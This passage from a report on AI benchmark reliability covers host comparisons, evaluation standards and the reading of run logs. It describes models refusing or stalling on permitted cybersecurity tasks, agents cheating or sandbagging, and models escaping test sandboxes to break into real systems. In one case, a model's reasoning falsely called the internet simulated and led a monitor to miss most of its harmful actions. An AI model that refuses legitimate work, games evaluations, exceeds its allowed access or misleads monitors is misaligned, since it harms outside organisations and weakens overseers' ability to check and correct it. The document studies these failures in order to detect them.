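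F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the host's tool calls that match an official one, and r is the share of official tool calls that the host matches. A second measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format.

Moonshot sets its limits in advance, as in a proficiency test, and bases them on repeatability. When it reran its own service with Kimi K2 Thinking, the average F1 was only 76%, because the model samples its replies at random. Moonshot therefore accepts any service with an F1 above 73%. In November 2025, 11 of 13 outside services passed. NovitaAI failed with 72.2% and Chutes with 68.1%, but Moonshot reached both through OpenRouter, so the fault may not have been theirs.

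The F1 scale is narrower than it looks, because a broken host that called a tool on every request would still score 66%. Moonshot's service called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests, so such a host would have 49% precision and 100% recall. Chutes, which called a tool 3,657 times, scored barely higher.

The two measures detect different faults. With an earlier version of the model, Groq's tool calls all had a valid format, but its F1 was 69.5%, below the 80% minimum for that version. Together met the F1 minimum, but 28% of its calls were invalid.

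vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such a comparison can lead to the cause. On vLLM, the open-source serving program, the earlier version made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. All but three of the 4,000 requests had returned a reply, so the number of failed requests gave no hint of a problem. Debugging uncovered three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that tells the model to begin its own turn, so the model often just continued the text.
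- It converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template copied the list's code into the prompt.
- Its parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

After the repairs, the model made about 1,000 valid calls and still made about 320 invalid ones. Its F1 was 83.6%, close to the 84% that Moonshot's service averaged when compared with itself. The model sometimes called tools not offered in the request, which Moonshot's service prevents with additional software. A host can therefore perform worse than the official service even if it runs the weights correctly.

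Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, and its own service supplies the assigned value. If that service had a bug, hosts without the bug would lose points. Moonshot has published half of the requests along with its own results, so outsiders can repeat that part of the comparison.

Moonshot AI later released a broader test with Kimi K2.6, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It first checks that the host enforces the right settings, because wrong ones had caused many of the anomalous scores that users reported. It then runs several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, on which Moonshot's own service scores 98.4%. AIME requires long replies, which expose memory faults and weight-compression losses that short benchmarks can miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

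### Current guidance and accreditation

In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), covers the statistics, including how to estimate a score's uncertainty and each question's difficulty.

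The International Network's guidance, from July 2026, builds on AI 800-2 and addresses several silent failures. It advises evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to check AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also advises them to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, in case the provider is serving a degraded model. This is a two-laboratory comparison with the developer's score as the assigned value. Such comparisons revealed the low LLaMA scores on MMLU and the Qwen scores that led Hugging Face to replace its maths grader.

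However, the International Network suggests making this comparison on an "exploratory" set, which it describes elsewhere as perhaps two to five questions. For a model that gets 80% right, a score on five questions has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the check would detect little except a total breakdown. A few hundred questions would be much more useful. Even then, a gap would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a fault, because the developer may have used a different prompt or scoring rule.

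ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is stricter. Under clause 7.7, laboratories must monitor the validity of their results and record them in a way that makes trends visible. The clause lists methods such as reference materials, check standards with control charts, repeat tests and blind samples. Laboratories must also take part in proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons where these are available and appropriate, and act when results fall outside limits set in advance.

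An accreditation body can certify that a laboratory meets this standard for particular tests, but it is unclear whether any evaluator has such accreditation for testing language models. Two recent AI accreditations fall under other standards, and neither shows that a benchmark score is correct. In June 2026, ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, accredited an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect the safety of robots and other physical AI systems under ISO/IEC 17020. Its British counterpart, UKAS, accredited the standards company BSI to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI.

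Singapore is developing a scheme specifically for AI testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the scheme would start by the third quarter of 2026. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents the standard as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable. A common method could prevent disagreements like the one over MMLU, but evaluators could still implement it incorrectly, and proficiency tests would help find those mistakes.

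## Finding failures by reading run logs

A comparison between laboratories can show that a harness scores a model too low, but it rarely shows why. When Kimi K2 made too few valid tool calls on vLLM, engineers found the three causes only by examining individual requests and replies, the kind of detail a run log records.

### What a log contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into three parts. The inputs are the instructions, the tools and the system prompt. The execution is the sequence of model messages, tool calls, tool outputs and error messages. The outputs are the agent's final answer and the grading, including what the grader received and why it decided as it did.

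A pass-or-fail score discards almost all of what a run log records. An agent that fails because its virtual machine lacks a program gets the same score as one that didn't know what to do, but the first agent's log contains the error "command not found". Kirgis and colleagues cite a team at Transluce, a research nonprofit, that raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

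Logs can be incomplete because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each add part of what the model receives. For example, a harness's own log would not show that OpenRouter had failed to pass on a reasoning setting.

### 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks

UK AISI examined the logs of nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 private cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a system or analyse a file to find a hidden string, the "flag". Each model made ten attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newest model from each of the two developers, which AISI calls A and B, solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

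The researchers first read failed attempts at ten tasks by hand. They counted messages, tool calls and tokens across all 6,390 logs, then used keyword searches and GPT-4.1 to look for specific problems in some of the logs.

| Problem | Models | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal in nearly every message | B4 | About 30% of attempts |
| Standard refusal sentence | B5 | 10% of attempts |
| Warning about the developer's usage policy | B5 | 31% of attempts |
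| Calling the task unsolvable, asking for help or giving the user instructions | B1, B2, B3 | 20% to 60% of messages on ten unsolved tasks |
| No tool call, although the scaffold required one | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |
| Little reasoning despite a "high" setting | A3, A4 | Few reasoning tokens overall |

The software failed to parse very few tool calls. B4 usually sent its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

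AISI did not rerun the models with these problems fixed, so it could not say how much they had lowered the scores. For B4, the effect depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused 30% of attempts at random, it would still have made about seven real attempts at each task, and its chance of solving the task at least once would have fallen only a little. If the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, it may have never tried as many as 21 of the 71 tasks. There is some evidence that they were concentrated. In a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks that no model solved, B4 made almost no use of the command line or Python on seven of them.

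Simple counts exposed the worst problem because B4's refusals produced a cluster of unusually long logs. Using GPT-4.1 to search 90 logs cost about £30 for each statement it looked for. At that rate, searching all 6,390 logs would have cost about £2,100 per statement, though the total would have been lower because successful attempts have shorter logs. AISI only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels, so the 20% to 60% in the table is less certain than the counts.

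### How faulty tasks halved the scores on tau-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues sort the problems found in run logs into three groups. A score may misstate what the agent can do, the agent's ability may not carry over to real use, or a correct result may hide a dangerous action. Silent failures belong to the first group, which also includes cases where agents look up the answers or models deliberately underperform.

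One demonstration of log analysis covered 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. It used pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has only a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of passing a task. Pass^5 also magnifies the effect of faults in the benchmark. If ambiguous instructions spoil 30% of attempts at random, even a perfect agent passes only 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time.

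The researchers began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, or on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They used these to write a rubric, then gave two AI judges the instructions, log, final answer and answer key for failed runs and asked whether the benchmark was at fault. Finally, they checked every task by hand and confirmed faults in 25:

- **Policy conflicts (nine tasks).** The answer key required something the airline's written policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket without a qualifying reason.
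- **Ambiguous instructions (eight tasks).** In one, the AI model playing the customer confused the direction of a flight.
- **Database, tool or grading errors (eight tasks).** One tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks was therefore about 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, so agents almost never passed a faulty task in all five trials.

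The rise alone does not prove that the tasks were faulty. Removing the hardest half of any benchmark would raise its scores, and the search started from tasks that agents usually failed. The manual review is better evidence, as is the Amazon researchers' separate review, which flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the manual review had also flagged. The agents might not score 40.0% on a repaired benchmark, because the repaired tasks could be harder or easier than the others. Nobody has rerun the agents to find out.

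A search that starts from failed runs also misses undeserved passes, such as those tau-bench gave an agent that did nothing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its audit of 150 runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures.

### A seven-step procedure

Researchers from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have written a common guide. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend that evaluators:

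1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking whether an evaluation worked as intended.
2. Put the logs in a searchable database.
3. Read some of them and look for patterns.
4. Turn the general question into signals that a program or model can detect.
5. Build a scanner, an automated tool that looks for those signals.
6. Compare its output with human labels.
7. Use the results to flag runs, repair tasks or analyse the data further.

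For the third step, they suggest sampling both passing and failing runs. They also recommend looking at runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

The guide's running example is a set of cybersecurity tests with unexpectedly low scores. The researchers read some of the logs and found that models were refusing to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they asked a language model to sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the log, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt.

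On 400 logs that a researcher had labelled, the scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for this test, so it is unclear which model produced these figures. After reviewing the errors, the researchers refined one category and tested the revised scanner against the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a fairer test, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend using one.

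In the example, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. This would be risky in a search for silent failures, because a faulty harness can produce such runs. Evaluators should count these runs by model and read a sample before removing any.

### When most flagged logs are false alarms

Like the jailbreak judges discussed earlier, scanners raise mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. A scanner's sensitivity is the share of faulty logs it flags (the judges' TPR), and its specificity is the share of sound logs it doesn't flag (1 − FPR). Suppose 1% of 10,000 logs contain a fault, and a scanner has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

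| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged logs, or about 15%, contain the fault. Reading the flagged logs identifies the false alarms but does not find the ten faulty logs that the scanner missed. Evaluators would have to read about 2,400 randomly chosen unflagged logs for a 95% chance of finding one of those ten. They can measure the scanner's sensitivity with less work by inserting known faults into copies of sound logs.

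Requiring two scanners to agree reduces false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would flag 81 faulty logs and about 25 sound ones, so 77% of the flags would be right. But they would miss 19 faulty logs instead of ten. Two language models probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that averages the confidence of several AI reviewers. The system also gives the reviewers the intended solution so they can recognise an unintended one. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, though CAISI notes that the system may have missed others.

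Measured error rates vary widely. On tau-bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones, a specificity of 52%. About two-thirds of its flags were correct, but that share depends on half the tasks being faulty. If only 1% of tasks had been faulty, the same error rates would have made about 2% of its flags correct. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that most scanners broadly agreed with human graders, but one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures was no better than chance.

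Many harness faults can be detected without a model's judgment. *Transect* (2026) distinguishes "structural" scanners, which extract recorded facts, from "judged" ones, which use a language model to classify behaviour. Stop codes, token counts and duplicate response identifiers are recorded facts, so a structural scanner can check them in every log with little compute.

### Anthropic's search through 481 million logs

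On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents by the next day. In each, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

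The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the logs had contained the evidence for up to three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

The first search also missed a set of logs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. These logs contained a fourth incident, from January. A scanner cannot find a fault in a log it never receives, so evaluators should compare the number of logs scanned with the number of runs they started.

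Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs, including many from training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million logs, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved only seven runs, but a second scanner with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 9,200 false alarms across the 9.2 million logs. Anthropic does not give the scanner's error rates. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a scanner that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

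A model's written reasoning can also mislead a scanner. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while its reasoning described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on this log, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it attributed the attacks largely to Claude's belief that the targets were simulated. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written.

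A much simpler test could have exposed the misconfiguration before any model ran. A script inside each environment could have checked whether it could reach an outside address, which should have been impossible. Anthropic says that checking all internet access in advance and monitoring the logs in real time would both have helped.

### Who notices the failures

The failures in earlier sections came to light in several ways.

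| Who noticed | Failure | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard users | LLaMA's low MMLU scores | Higher scores in the LLaMA paper |
| Leaderboard user | Colons that ended GSM8K answers | Truncated replies, and higher scores without the colon |
| Outside researcher | Correct answers rejected on CORE-Bench | The agent's answers |
| Rival developer | Claude's refusals graded as harmful replies | Replies that the grader had marked as failures |
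| The evaluator | Cached verdicts in Anand's study of AI judges | Duplicate response identifiers |

Outsiders often had information the evaluators lacked, such as a second score or experience with the same model elsewhere. Evaluators have better access to the logs but may have no reason to suspect a plausible score. Their own reviews can depend on a tip from outside. Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and CAISI began searching after other users reported that agents on SWE-bench Verified had looked up future versions of the code.

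These cases can't show which route finds the most failures. Evaluators may never mention a bug they catch before publication, so their own reviews are probably underrepresented, and failures that nobody has noticed are missing.

Publishing run logs would let outsiders look for the causes of suspicious scores. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun publishing theirs. Kirgis and colleagues want this to become standard for new models and benchmarks, with redaction or restricted access where logs contain private information or test answers. They also propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

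### Can log reading replace formal checks?

If evaluators can find the cause of a failure in the logs, they might reasonably read logs instead of running gauge studies and keeping control charts. Reading a few dozen logs takes far fewer resources than running ten models through three harnesses, and it can uncover faults nobody thought to test for. AISI found B4's refusals without a second harness or a reference score.

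Kirgis and colleagues call log analysis necessary but do not claim it is sufficient. Some faults lie outside the logs. METR (2026) lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that no agent's log could have contained. Other faults leave every log looking normal. When Epoch AI's code ran GPT-5 on medium instead of high, no single reply would have looked wrong. A judge that has become slightly stricter can also give a sensible reason for every verdict.

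Logs also don't reliably show the size of an effect. They showed that B4 had refused many tasks, but measuring how much the refusals affected its score would have required new runs.

Some faults are easier to find in the benchmark's own files than in run logs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses language models to compare task descriptions, reference solutions and grading code, with logs as optional evidence. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15.

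Critics also object that using AI models to read logs only shifts the measurement problem to those models. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task. That is plausible, but GPT-5's false alarms on tau-bench show that the scanner needs checking too. Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner more than once to see whether its labels change, and validating it again whenever the model behind it changes.
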